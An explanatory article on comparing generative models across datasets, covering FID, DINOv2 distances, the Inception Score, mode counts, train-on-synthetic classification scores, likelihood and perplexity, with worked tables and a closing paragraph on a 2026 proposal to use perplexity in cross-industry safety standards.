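# Comparing generative models across datasets: dataset-specific scores and distribution-level distances

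## What does it take to compare two generative models?

A generative model learns from a dataset and produces new samples that should follow the same distribution as the data. Image generators, language models and programs that propose new molecules are all examples. The distribution of the real data is usually written p, and the distribution of the model's samples q. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a set of machine-learning tutorials, uses the example of a model that generates images of cats. The model has to approximate the distribution of all possible cat images, and evaluating it means measuring the difference between q and p.

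No one can write down the distribution p of real cat photographs. Researchers have a finite set of these photographs, which they treat as samples from p, and they can generate as many images as they want from a model's distribution q. Comparing two generative models means using these samples to decide which model's q is closer to p.

### Why there is no answer key

A classifier is much easier to evaluate than a generative model. Each test image has a true label, and the error rate on unseen images is a good estimate of the classifier's error in general. A generated image has no true counterpart. Gao, Sun and Su (2025) explain in *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison* that a generator's quality depends on how closely its whole distribution matches that of the data, so comparing single outputs with single real images is not enough. A cat unlike any in the training set may be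 a correct output. Conversely, a program that stored the training set and returned its pictures at random would produce flawless images but nothing new. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) point out in *Are GANs Created Equal?* that such a program would score perfectly on both image metrics then in common use.

*A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) separates two difficulties. The field has not agreed on a counterpart to the error rate, and samples may not be enough to estimate whichever quantity is chosen. Total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q give to any one event, is a natural choice but runs into the second difficulty. When the space of possible samples is rich enough, a procedure that uses real samples to choose between two models can guarantee only that the chosen model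 is at most about three times as far from p as the rejected one. Aiyer and colleagues show that no amount of data brings that factor below three. Precise estimates become possible if the distance covers only a sufficiently limited collection of tests, such as average brightness or the presence of a bed, but it then misses differences outside those tests.

### Three families of score

Task and label scores evaluate generated samples by using them in a problem that has right answers. In *Beyond Realism*, Simionescu and Costa (2026) train one classifier on generated samples only and another of the same kind on real samples, then test both on held-out real data. Their quality measure is the first classifier's result divided by the second's, capped at one. This allows the familiar test error to be used again, but the score applies only to the chosen task, feature representation, data split and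 classifier. The Inception Score, which *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018) counts among the field's ad hoc criteria, also belongs to this family because it uses the labels that an image classifier gives to generated pictures.

Likelihood measures how probable the model makes real data that it has not seen. The evaluator computes log q(x) for each held-out real sample x and averages the results. Perplexity, the usual metric for language models, is the same average in another form. Computing likelihood requires no labels or second network, but the evaluator must be able to compute q(x), which is infeasible for many models. A good likelihood also may not indicate good samples. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) showed that for high-dimensional data such as images, likelihood and the visual quality of samples are largely independent.

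The remaining family consists of distances between sets of samples. The evaluator draws a set of samples from the model and computes how far it is from a set of real samples. This works for any model that can produce samples, which largely explains the approach's popularity. Few ways of computing such a distance are robust in high dimensions. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* mentions maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average similarities within and between the two sets; optimal transport, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other; and training a classifier to tell the sets apart. For images, the standard choice has long been the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower values are better.

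Human judgement belongs to none of these families and is often used as a check on them. But Manduchi, Pandey and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI* that it costs money, that raters are inconsistent, and that people judge one sample at a time, so they cannot see how well a model covers the data as a whole.

### Encoders, feature vectors and reference sets

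A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers, and distances between such lists correspond poorly to how similar the images look to people. Theis and colleagues demonstrated this with small crops from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. They moved the cropping window diagonally, one pixel at a time, and found the original crop nearest to the shifted one. After a shift of two pixels, the nearest crop was a different picture, although the image had hardly changed to the eye.

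Evaluators therefore compare images after passing them through an encoder, or feature extractor, which is a pretrained network that turns each image into a shorter list of numbers called a feature vector. They hope that images with similar content will have vectors that are close together. Inception-v3, the encoder used in FID, is a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs in a thousand categories. Its vectors usually contain 2,048 numbers, according to *MIND* (2026). DINOv2, a newer encoder, was trained on 142 million images without labels.

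The full procedure has four steps. The evaluator chooses a reference set of real samples, often the training set or part of it. The model then generates a large number of samples, typically tens of thousands for images. The same encoder converts both sets into feature vectors, and a formula computes one number from the two sets of vectors. That number describes the model's distance from this reference set, as measured with this encoder. It estimates the distance between q and p only to the extent that the reference set represents p and the encoder preserves the differences that matter.

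### Two models, faces and bedrooms

Results from *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) provide a small example. The paper evaluates 41 image models, each trained on one of four datasets. For two methods, it includes one network trained on FFHQ, a collection of portrait photographs, and another trained on the bedroom pictures of the LSUN collection. The first method, Projected GAN, is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator is trained against a second network that distinguishes real images from generated ones. The second, Unleashing Transformers, uses a transformer network to predict a set of discrete codes, from which a decoder builds the image.

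Stein and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance on Inception features (FID) and on DINOv2 features (FD-DINOv2), using 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images each time. They also paid more than a thousand people to judge whether individual images were real or generated. The human error rate is the share of images they misjudged, so a higher rate means more convincing images.

| Dataset | Model | FID (lower is better) | FD-DINOv2 (lower is better) | Human error rate (higher is better) |
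|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Projected GAN | 3.46 | 592.26 | 12% ± 1 |
| Faces | Unleashing Transformers | 9.02 | 393.45 | 17% ± 1 |
| Bedrooms | Projected GAN | 2.23 | 636.35 | 14% ± 2 |
| Bedrooms | Unleashing Transformers | 3.58 | 440.04 | 21% ± 2 |

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Comparing two models on one dataset, for example to see which generates better faces, requires the least from a score. The score's absolute value need not mean anything, as long as the score ranks the models correctly under identical conditions and the gap between them is larger than chance would produce.

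Gao and colleagues show why this helps, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far q is from p. It equals the average of log p(x) minus the average of log q(x), both taken over real data. The first average is very hard to estimate because p is unknown. But it is the same for both models, so subtracting one divergence from the other cancels it and leaves only the averages of log q(x) for the two models, whose distributions are known. With two datasets, p differs between the two divergences, so the first averages no longer cancel.

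Comparing two models still requires ruling out chance. Gao and colleagues examined a diffusion model that had an FID of 4.67 with 50 steps and 4.16 with 100. The two FID values alone do not show whether the gap is an accident of the test sample. Their method, which puts a confidence interval on the difference in divergence, confirmed that the model was better with 100 steps.

Even this easiest comparison has no single answer for the faces. Projected GAN is far ahead on FID but far behind on FD-DINOv2. The human judgements agree with FD-DINOv2, though participants could judge only realism.

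Judging whether Projected GAN is better at bedrooms than at faces requires a score with the same zero and the same unit on both datasets. FID has neither. Lucic and colleagues computed it between sets of real images from the same dataset, where a perfect measure would give zero. With samples of 10,000 images, the average was 1.25 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 2.27 on CelebA (celebrity faces) and 5.19 on CIFAR-10. A flawless generator would therefore look about four times worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Stein and colleagues used a different sample size, so these values cannot simply be subtracted from the ones in the table, but they make it hard to conclude anything from the drop in Projected GAN's FID from 3.46 on faces to 2.23 on bedrooms. Its FD-DINOv2 rises from 592 to 636, and the human error rates of 12% and 14% are too close to tell apart.

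Choosing a method for general use requires ranking several models over many datasets. Averaging their raw scores works poorly when the datasets have different scales. In *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*, Painsky (2026) gives the example of two datasets with typical errors of around 0.1 and around 100, where the average depends almost entirely on the second. A common remedy is to rank the models within each dataset and average the ranks. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) defends its own ranking on the grounds that this avoids comparing raw values on incompatible scales. *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that make predictions from tables of data, also standardises scores within each dataset to preserve the size of the gaps between models, and found that the two approaches gave nearly the same rankings.

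Ranking models requires only a correct order on each dataset, but the overall result also depends on how the ranks are combined. In Painsky's example, one algorithm comes first on one dataset and second on four, while another comes first on two and third on three. The second algorithm has more wins, but the first has the better average rank, 1.8 against 2.2. Ranks also discard the size of a lead, so Projected GAN's FID advantage of 5.56 on faces counts the same as its advantage of 1.35 on bedrooms. Any conclusion about future datasets also assumes that they will resemble the ones already in the collection. There may be no overall winner. Across four datasets, Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any of the GAN variants they tested was consistently better than an early version of the method.

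In the small example, Projected GAN comes first on both datasets by FID, and Unleashing Transformers comes first on both by FD-DINOv2. The top model stays the same across datasets but changes with the score. Stability across datasets is useful, but it cannot show that a score measures the right thing.

### How a score depends on its dataset

Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2022) wrote in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* that finding evaluation metrics that work across domains is an important unresolved problem. A score can depend on a dataset in at least five ways, some of which do little harm until the comparison includes a second dataset.

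- Some scores need class labels, or borrow the categories of an existing classifier. Those categories may have no bearing on a collection that contains only bedrooms.
- A task score inherits its task. Generated portraits might be good material for training a program that estimates age, and there is no corresponding test for a bedroom.
- Every distance refers to particular reference samples. A different selection of real faces, or the same faces resized by another method, gives a different value for the same model.
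- The encoder brings its own training data. Manduchi and colleagues observe that metrics built on a pretrained network work well within that network's domain, and seem to overlook important features or overweight arbitrary ones elsewhere. For FD and MMD alike, *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) reports a strong dependence on the feature extractor. In tests on text generators, *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) found that four different distances gave almost identical rankings as long as the encoder stayed the same (the average rank correlation was 0.97), whereas changing the encoder moved several models substantially.
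- The numerical scale varies with the data, as the MNIST and CIFAR-10 values show, and also with the encoder. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, warn that raw Fréchet distances from different encoders can differ by orders of magnitude. Projected GAN's faces are 3.46 away from the real ones on Inception features and 592.26 away on DINOv2 features, and neither number says by itself whether that is far.

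## Why does a score built for one dataset or task fail on another?

Class labels are the most obvious way for a score to depend on a dataset, and the Inception Score is the best-studied example. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* as an automatic replacement for paid human judges. The judges' results varied with the design of the task, and the judges became much better at spotting fakes after feedback on their mistakes. A pretrained classifier produces the same output for the same image every time, so Salimans and colleagues used the Inception network and its thousand ImageNet categories.

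### How the Inception Score works

For each generated image x, the classifier outputs p(y|x), a list of probabilities over the labels y. An image of one clear object should put nearly all the probability on one label. The average of these lists over all generated images is p(y), and if the generator produces many kinds of object, p(y) should be spread over many labels. The score combines the two:

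IS = exp( E KL( p(y|x) || p(y) ) )

E is the average over generated images, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, applied here to two lists of label probabilities.

Barratt and Sharma derive the score's range in *A Note on the Inception Score* by writing it in terms of entropy, which measures how spread out a list of probabilities is. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and ln K when K labels share it equally. The logarithm of the score equals H(y) − H(y|x), the entropy of the averaged list minus the average entropy of the individual lists. This difference lies between 0 and ln K, so the score lies between 1 and K, the number of classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet.

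A classifier with only three labels (cat, dog and bird) makes the behaviour easy to check.

| Generated images | Entropy of averaged labels | Average entropy per image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three animals equally often, each label certain | 1.099 | 0 | 3.00 |
| All three equally often, 90% on one label and 5% on each other | 1.099 | 0.394 | 2.02 |
| Cats and dogs equally often, no birds, each label certain | 0.693 | 0 | 2.00 |
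| 80% cats, 10% dogs, 10% birds, each label certain | 0.639 | 0 | 1.89 |
| Cats only, each label certain | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the second row, each image contributes 0.9 ln(0.9 ÷ 0.333) + 2 × 0.05 ln(0.05 ÷ 0.333) = 0.704, and the exponential of 0.704 is 2.02. A generator that never produces a bird scores almost the same as one that produces all three animals a little less clearly. The generator in the fourth row scores lower than the one without birds, even if 80% of the real images are cats and its proportions are therefore exactly right.

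This can happen because the formula doesn't use any real images. A program that stored one easily recognized picture for each ImageNet class and returned the thousand pictures in rotation would earn the maximum score of 1,000, even though its images would never vary within a class. Images can also score highly without showing objects. Barratt and Sharma started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the classifier confidently assigned each image to a chosen label, cycling through all the labels. These images scored 986. When they applied the same procedure to the output of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, the score reached 900, but the images looked no more natural than before.

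Salimans and colleagues had warned that optimising the score directly would produce such images, and recommended it only as a rough guide for models trained by some other criterion. They had reasonable evidence for that use. Paid workers correctly classified 78.7% of images in an even mix of real CIFAR-10 images and the best model's output. Their accuracy fell to 71.4% when the researchers kept only the 1% of samples with the best Inception Scores. Models that had partly collapsed into repetitive output scored low, and real images scored highest.

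Real images no longer score highest. In the 2026 evaluation by Yang and colleagues, ImageNet validation photographs score 232, while the generators in the main comparison score between 257 and 319. The score can still distinguish a very poor ImageNet generator from a decent one, but above the score of real photographs, a higher value is not evidence that a generator's images match them more closely.

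### Faces, bedrooms and small photographs

Barratt and Sharma found researchers using the Inception Score on bedrooms, flowers and celebrity faces. ImageNet has no labels for bedrooms or faces, though it has labels for four-poster beds, quilts, wigs and sunglasses. A portrait generator could therefore raise its score by adding a wider range of accessories, while changing how varied the faces are might have little effect.

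Switching to a classifier that includes the right category does not help. A classifier with a "bedroom" label would assign it to every output of a perfect bedroom generator. The averaged list and the individual lists would then be identical, and the score would be 1, its minimum, because the formula measures only variety between classes and all the images belong to one class.

CIFAR-10's ten classes are ordinary animals and vehicles, but when Barratt and Sharma ran the Inception network on the real images, its ten most common predictions included moving van, threshing machine, hartebeest and milk can. The network also split the probability for "cat" among ImageNet's many breeds. The entropy of its predictions averaged 4.66 bits per image, compared with 1.97 for ImageNet validation images and 6.51 for random pixels. By this measure, its output on real CIFAR-10 photographs was closer to its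 output on noise than on ImageNet photographs.

The score also depends on which implementation of the network the evaluator uses. The same CIFAR-10 images scored 9.74 with one implementation of Inception-v3 and 10.85 with another, although the two classified ImageNet about equally well. According to Barratt and Sharma, a difference this large could account for many published improvements.

One attempted fix, the Mode Score, adds the training data's label frequencies to the formula. It takes the average distance between each image's predicted label probabilities and those frequencies, then subtracts the distance between the generator's average label probabilities and the same frequencies. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) shows that this is equivalent to the Inception Score. Both distances contain the same sum over the training frequencies, which cancels and leaves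 H(y) − H(y|x), the logarithm of the Inception Score.

*Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D(x)) Alternative* (2017) proposes a different score for data with uneven classes and suggests training a separate classifier for each dataset. Barratt and Sharma also recommend matching the classifier to the dataset. This makes the labels meaningful, but the scores are then not comparable across datasets. An Inception Score computed with a CIFAR-10 classifier cannot exceed 10, so a 9 would be close to the maximum on CIFAR-10 but very poor on ImageNet.

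### Counting modes

Some scores rely on a dataset whose complete contents are known. A mode is a cluster of similar samples in a distribution, such as the handwritten sevens in a collection of digits. GANs often produce only some of the modes, a failure called mode collapse. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016), which proposes a training method to reduce mode collapse, measures it on stacked MNIST. Each image in this dataset consists of three random MNIST digits, one in each colour channel, so there are 1,000 equally likely combinations. The evaluator generates 25,600 images, uses a classifier to identify the three digits in each, and counts the distinct combinations.

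For this dataset, the count shows how many of the expected kinds of image a generator produces. This usually can't be measured, because nobody has a full list of, say, the kinds of cat photograph that a generator ought to produce. The count also detects differences in diversity that people miss. When the same paper compared CIFAR-10 models trained in four ways, their samples looked equally good and equally varied, but other measurements showed clear differences in diversity.

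The counting rule is lenient. A perfect generator would produce each combination about 26 times, but a generator that produced one combination at a tenth of that rate would still have about a 92% chance of producing it at least once, and the combination would count as fully covered. Researchers therefore also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the generated combinations and an even distribution. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) lists six models that reach all 1,000 combinations, with divergences from 0.029 to 1.49. The model at 1.49 has a much less even distribution than PacGAN, which reaches only 992 combinations but has a divergence of 0.28.

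Even on stacked MNIST, a mode count is hard to interpret without the details of the experiment. The *Unrolled* paper found that networks of ordinary size covered all 1,000 modes without its method, so it used smaller networks to make the test harder. With ten unrolling steps, the method covered an average of 327 modes when the discriminator, the GAN's second network, was a quarter of the generator's size, and 817 when it was half the size. *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) lists 49 modes for the same method in a third set-up, taken from earlier work.

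Changing the dataset can reverse the ranking of two models. Lin and colleagues used the same network designs on two artificial datasets, one with eight clusters of points in a ring and one with 25 clusters in a grid. A GAN trained with minibatch discrimination covered an average of 23.8 of the grid's 25 clusters, compared with 17.3 for an ordinary GAN. On the ring, it covered 4.3 of the eight clusters, while the ordinary GAN covered 6.3.

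Lin and colleagues point out that modes can be counted only where they are known, which may not be the case for real photographs. For celebrity faces, they had to use another test. They generated batches of 1,024 faces, selected the 20 closest pairs in each batch and asked three people whether any pair were duplicates. Depending on the size of the discriminator, an ordinary GAN produced duplicates in 42% to 100% of batches, and their own method in 0% to 33%. Both tests concern diversity, but a number of digit combinations can't be converted into a rate of duplicate faces. Scores tied to the rules of other fields, such as the share of generated molecules that are chemically valid, are equally hard to transfer.

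### Training on generated data and testing on real data

A downstream task can be a broader test than a list of modes. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, replaced every image in the ImageNet training set with a generated image of the same class. They trained a ResNet-50 classifier on the generated images and measured its accuracy on real validation images, which is the Classification Accuracy Score (CAS). If the generator has learned how images and labels go together, the classifier should do as well as one trained on real photographs.

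They compared BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN at the time, with two models trained by likelihood. HAM predicts an image piece by piece, and VQ-VAE-2 compresses images into discrete codes and learns to generate new codes. Accuracy in the table is the share of real images for which the classifier's top label was correct.

| Training images | Resolution | Accuracy on real images | Inception Score | FID (lower is better) |
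|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 128 × 128 | 68.8% | 165 | 1.61 |
| BigGAN-deep | 128 × 128 | 40.6% | 71 | 4.22 |
| HAM | 128 × 128 | 54.1% | 17 | 46.05 |
| Real | 256 × 256 | 73.1% | 332 | 2.47 |
| BigGAN-deep | 256 × 256 | 42.7% | 109 | 11.78 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 256 × 256 | 54.8% | 43 | 38.05 |
| BigGAN-deep, least varied setting | 256 × 256 | 5.1% | 339 | 20.75 |
| VQ-VAE-2 copies of real images | 256 × 256 | 69.9% | 204 | 8.69 |

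BigGAN-deep beats the likelihood models on both the Inception Score and FID, but its images are much worse for training a classifier. A classifier trained on them recognised no real hot-air balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas. One trained on images from VQ-VAE-2, a likelihood model, had above-zero accuracy in every class and was more accurate than the BigGAN-deep classifier in 87.6% of classes.

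The "least varied setting" comes from truncation, which restricts the random numbers fed into the generator to values near the centre. The images become cleaner and more typical, but also more alike. At the tightest setting, BigGAN-deep has a higher Inception Score than the real training images, and a classifier trained on its output is right 5% of the time. Across the truncation settings, the correlation between the Inception Score and accuracy was −0.86. The same trade of variety for typical examples may help to explain why recent generators score above real photographs. (The values of 332 and 232 for real ImageNet images come from different image sets and evaluations, so they do not conflict.)

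For the last row, Ravuri and Vinyals compressed real images with VQ-VAE-2 and reconstructed them. The copies look almost identical to the originals and lower the classifier's accuracy by only about three percentage points. But their FID is 8.69, which is worse than the 7.42 that BigGAN-deep gets at a moderate truncation setting, where its images yield an accuracy of only 39%. On this evidence, CAS tracks the usefulness of ImageNet images much better than either of the other scores.

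A high CAS still does not prove that a generator has learned the distribution. A program that copied the training set would score the same as the real data. A generator that produced realistic images half the time and pure noise the other half could also score well, because the noise looks nothing like the test photographs and may not affect how the classifier labels them.

The ranking changes with the dataset. On CIFAR-10, an older GAN led with 76.4%, ahead of PixelIQN (74.3%) and PixelCNN (64.0%), which generate images pixel by pixel. BigGAN reached 71.9%. The ImageNet test used different models, so the reversal is only suggestive. A second task on ImageNet gives clearer evidence. Ravuri and Vinyals added generated images to the real ones instead of replacing them. The less varied BigGAN-deep images, which had been poor replacements, now worked best and improved top-five accuracy by about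 0.2 percentage points at some settings. VQ-VAE-2 did worse than BigGAN-deep. The models, data and classifier design were the same, so the change of task altered the ranking.

### Can one task protocol cover several datasets?

The approach is older than CAS. Ravuri and Vinyals count at least four independent discoveries of it, including one for medical data under the name "train on synthetic, test on real". It remains common. *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation* (2026) uses it with ResNet-50 on a 100-class version of ImageNet, and other recent work tries to standardize it across datasets.

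*No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026) includes only datasets that allow multi-class classification, and compares models only when their classifiers train on equal numbers of synthetic samples. *TraceDiffusion* (2026) applies one fixed procedure to chest X-rays and celebrity faces. It turns each label into a yes-or-no question and takes the same number of positive and negative examples from every source of images. These rules remove accidental differences in the amount of data or the classifier's settings. But recognising a disease and recognising a facial attribute are still different problems, so similar accuracies on them do not necessarily mean that the generators are similar.

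Dividing by the result for real data, as *Beyond Realism* does, seems to solve this. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio for tabular data, averaging results over three kinds of predictor. For classification, it uses AUROC, which is 1 when every positive case is ranked above every negative case and 0.5 for random guessing. A ratio near 1 means the synthetic data are about as useful as the real data.

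The top of this scale has a clear meaning on every dataset, but the bottom depends on how well the predictor does with real data. If real data give an AUROC of 0.95, synthetic data that are useless for training the predictor get a ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or 0.53. If real data give only 0.60, equally useless synthetic data get 0.83. Averaging these ratios would therefore favour generators tested on datasets where even real data are of little help.

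Scores for different tasks may have no shared unit. *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility* (2026) collects results for finding objects, outlining them and estimating their position in space, and notes that the usual measures for these tasks do not form a common scale. It also examines whether general measures of similarity between real and synthetic images predict usefulness. Across 20 dataset variants, with scores standardised within each group of datasets, the correlation with usefulness was 0.586 for a measure called SADGE and 0.556 for one based on DINOv2. Correlations of this size account for roughly a third of the variation in usefulness, so a general measure can help narrow down candidates but is a poor substitute for testing on the task itself.

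### When should a task score be preferred?

Someone who wants synthetic X-rays to train a diagnostic program needs to know whether the program will recognise disease in real patients. A task score measures that directly, so they have little reason to care about the overall distance between two distributions. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) similarly judges the value of synthetic text and code by how well models perform on real tasks. *Beyond Realism* also ties a criterion's relevance to the intended application. Its protocol lets evaluators define a substitute task when a dataset has no labels, though the score then depends partly on which task they choose.

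Ravuri and Vinyals give an example from speech. A recogniser has to work out the words in any recording, including noisy ones, so its model of speech must cover unusual sounds. A synthesiser only has to produce realistic speech, so its model can leave some sounds out. The same flaw could therefore ruin recognition but go unnoticed in synthesis. A single general score weighs realism against coverage in a fixed way, and no fixed weighting can suit both uses.

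The argument against task-based scores is that many generators have no single use. Barratt and Sharma expect a model's exact application to become harder to identify as models become parts of larger systems, and conclude that the field needs good measures that don't depend on the application. Alaa and colleagues regard the Inception Score as a domain-specific score that researchers devised because they lacked measures that work across domains. But general measures also have problems. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran a set of simple checks and concluded that all current measures of fidelity and diversity are flawed.

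Task scores also take time and money to compute because each one requires training at least one new model. In 2019, a single CAS evaluation on rented hardware took ten hours and cost about $15, or took 45 minutes and cost about $85. That is small compared with the cost of training a large generator, but too slow for checking progress every few minutes. It may also be unclear why a task score is low, although results for individual classes can help.

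A task score is the better choice when the user knows which task the generated samples are for and has labelled real data for testing. The test should closely match the planned use, because generators ranked differently when their images replaced the real training images than when they supplemented them. A general distance is more suitable when the uses are open-ended, labels are missing or the datasets share no meaningful task. If a user is choosing between two X-ray generators for one diagnostic program, the program's results on real X-rays should outweigh a better FID.

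## Can likelihood serve as a common measure?

Likelihood needs no labels, downstream task or encoder, so it avoids several of the choices that make task and label scores hard to transfer between datasets. Its definition is the same for photographs, text and tables of numbers, which makes it an obvious candidate for a common measure.

### Nats, bits and perplexity

The probability of any particular image or document is extremely small, so evaluators average its logarithm, the log-likelihood log q(x). Higher values are better, though many papers report −log q(x), for which lower is better. The result is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

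Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that the value in bits, −log2 q(x), is also the minimum number of bits needed to encode x so that anyone with the same model can recover it exactly. A model that predicts the data well can therefore compress it well.

Larger samples need more bits, so evaluators divide by size. For images, they usually divide by the number of pixel values to get bits per dimension. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each normally an integer from 0 to 255. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 integers would score 8 bits per dimension.

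For text, the usual divisor is the number of tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model predicts one at a time. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities over all tokens is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. A model that always split its probability equally among ten tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 10.

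Many image models treat pixel values as continuous and output a probability density, which has no upper limit. Such a model could reach an arbitrarily high likelihood by placing ever narrower spikes on the 256 integer pixel values. Theis and colleagues describe the standard remedy of adding uniform random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel value. The average log-likelihood on the noisy images then cannot exceed that of a corresponding discrete model on the original images, so the spikes no longer help.

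### Why perfect models get different scores

Let p be the distribution of the real data, as before. Adding and subtracting log p(x) splits the average score into two parts:

E[−log q(x)] = E[−log p(x)] + E[log p(x) − log q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p || q)

All the averages are over real data. H(p), the entropy of the data, is the same for every model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p || q) is the increase in average negative log-likelihood from using q instead of p, and it is zero only when p and q match.

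An artificial example with black-and-white pixels shows the effect. Each pixel is independently white with a probability of 50% in one dataset and 90% in the other. A perfect model uses the correct probability for each dataset, while a flawed model uses 70% for both.

| Dataset | Model | Score in bits per pixel | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% white | Perfect | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
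| 50% white | Assumes 70% | 1.126 | 1.000 | 0.126 |
| 90% white | Perfect | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| 90% white | Assumes 70% | 0.637 | 0.469 | 0.168 |

The flawed model scores 0.637 on the second dataset, which looks much better than the perfect model's 1.000 on the first. When two models are scored on the same dataset, as in the comparison by Gao and colleagues, the entropy cancels, so the difference between their scores is exactly the difference in KL divergence.

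The KL column would be a good common scale because zero means a perfect match on any dataset and the unit is the same everywhere. But for real photographs, an evaluator can compute only the score column, since nobody knows their entropy. Dividing by the number of dimensions does not remove the entropy from the score.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model with an exactly computable likelihood, on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles. Glow scored about 3.5 bits per dimension on unseen CIFAR-10 images but only about 2.4 on photographs of house numbers, a kind of image absent from its training data. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so the model rated the house numbers as more likely. Other types of model showed the same pattern.

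This is possible because the score on house numbers is their entropy plus their divergence from the model. House numbers tend to have plain backgrounds and less varied pixel values, so their entropy is low enough to offset a large divergence. Nalisnick and colleagues also found that they could raise an image's likelihood by reducing its contrast. A better likelihood on one dataset than on another is therefore not evidence that the model fits the first one better.

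### A model that produces 99% noise

Even on a single dataset, likelihood is a poor guide to how samples look, and Theis and colleagues show why with a mixture. Suppose g is an excellent model of CIFAR-10 and n produces random noise. A third model uses g 1% of the time and n the other 99%, so the probability it gives to an image x is 0.01 g(x) + 0.99 n(x). The noise term cannot be negative, so

log[0.01 g(x) + 0.99 n(x)] ≥ log[0.01 g(x)] = log g(x) − log 100

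The mixture loses at most log 100, or 4.61 nats (6.64 bits), per image, which is about 0.002 bits per dimension over 3,072 dimensions. If g scored 3.00 bits per dimension, the mixture would score at worst about 3.002, and a table with two decimal places would show no difference. The log-likelihoods of different models on CIFAR-10 images can differ by thousands of nats. Anyone who looked at a few samples from the mixture would reject it.

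Conversely, a model that stores the training images and adds imperceptible noise to them produces excellent samples but assigns very low probability to unseen images. Likelihood therefore detects this memorisation, but not if one sample in a hundred comes from g instead. That mixture still produces near-copies of training images 99% of the time, and its log-likelihood is again at most 4.61 nats below that of g.

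This happens because KL(p || q) heavily penalises a model for assigning almost no probability to real data, but only lightly penalises it for assigning probability to unrealistic samples. Theis and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a single Gaussian to data with separate clusters. The Gaussian with the highest likelihood covers all the clusters and the empty space between them. Minimising MMD instead gives a Gaussian that fits one cluster well and misses other parts of the data.

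They do not conclude that likelihood is wrong. The noisy mixture may be useless for generating pictures, but it would still be good at filling in missing pixels or classifying an image, because g assigns a real photograph a far higher probability than n does, and so gets nearly all the weight in the calculation. Likelihood suits uses such as compression and prediction, where the model receives real data, better than uses where people look at what it generates.

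### Text and the choice of tokeniser

Perplexity has an additional problem because different language models divide text into different tokens. The program that does the dividing is called a tokeniser. In the following invented example, three models predict the same passage of 1,000 bytes. (A byte is the storage for one ordinary English character.)

| Model | Tokens in the passage | Total cost in bits | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
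|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, shorter tokens | 250 | 800 | 9.2 | 0.80 |
| B, longer tokens | 200 | 800 | 16.0 | 0.80 |
| C, shorter tokens | 250 | 900 | 12.1 | 0.90 |

Models A and B give the passage the same total probability, but B splits it into fewer tokens. B therefore averages 4 bits per token, compared with 3.2 for A, and its perplexity is 2⁴ = 16, compared with 2³·² = 9.2. Model C predicts the passage worse than B but still has a lower perplexity. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens ranks the models correctly. Taylor and McCoy also warn in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that tokenisers create systematic differences in perplexity, and they propose a benchmark that corrects for them.

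Bits per byte makes different models comparable on one text, but scores on different texts still depend on each text's entropy. Computer code and newspaper articles are not equally predictable, and most Chinese characters take three bytes in UTF-8, so a byte of Chinese and a byte of English hold different amounts of text. A single average can also hide a model's poor fit to some kinds of writing. In *Paloma*, Bhagia, Hofmann and colleagues (2023) argue against assuming that perplexity on one distribution carries over to others. Their benchmark measures how well models fit 585 text domains, from the New York Times website to a Reddit forum on depression.

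### The 2026 dispute over perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using perplexity to compare models across the industry. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. He therefore wanted perplexity to be used to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. About a week later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted labs to agree on limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

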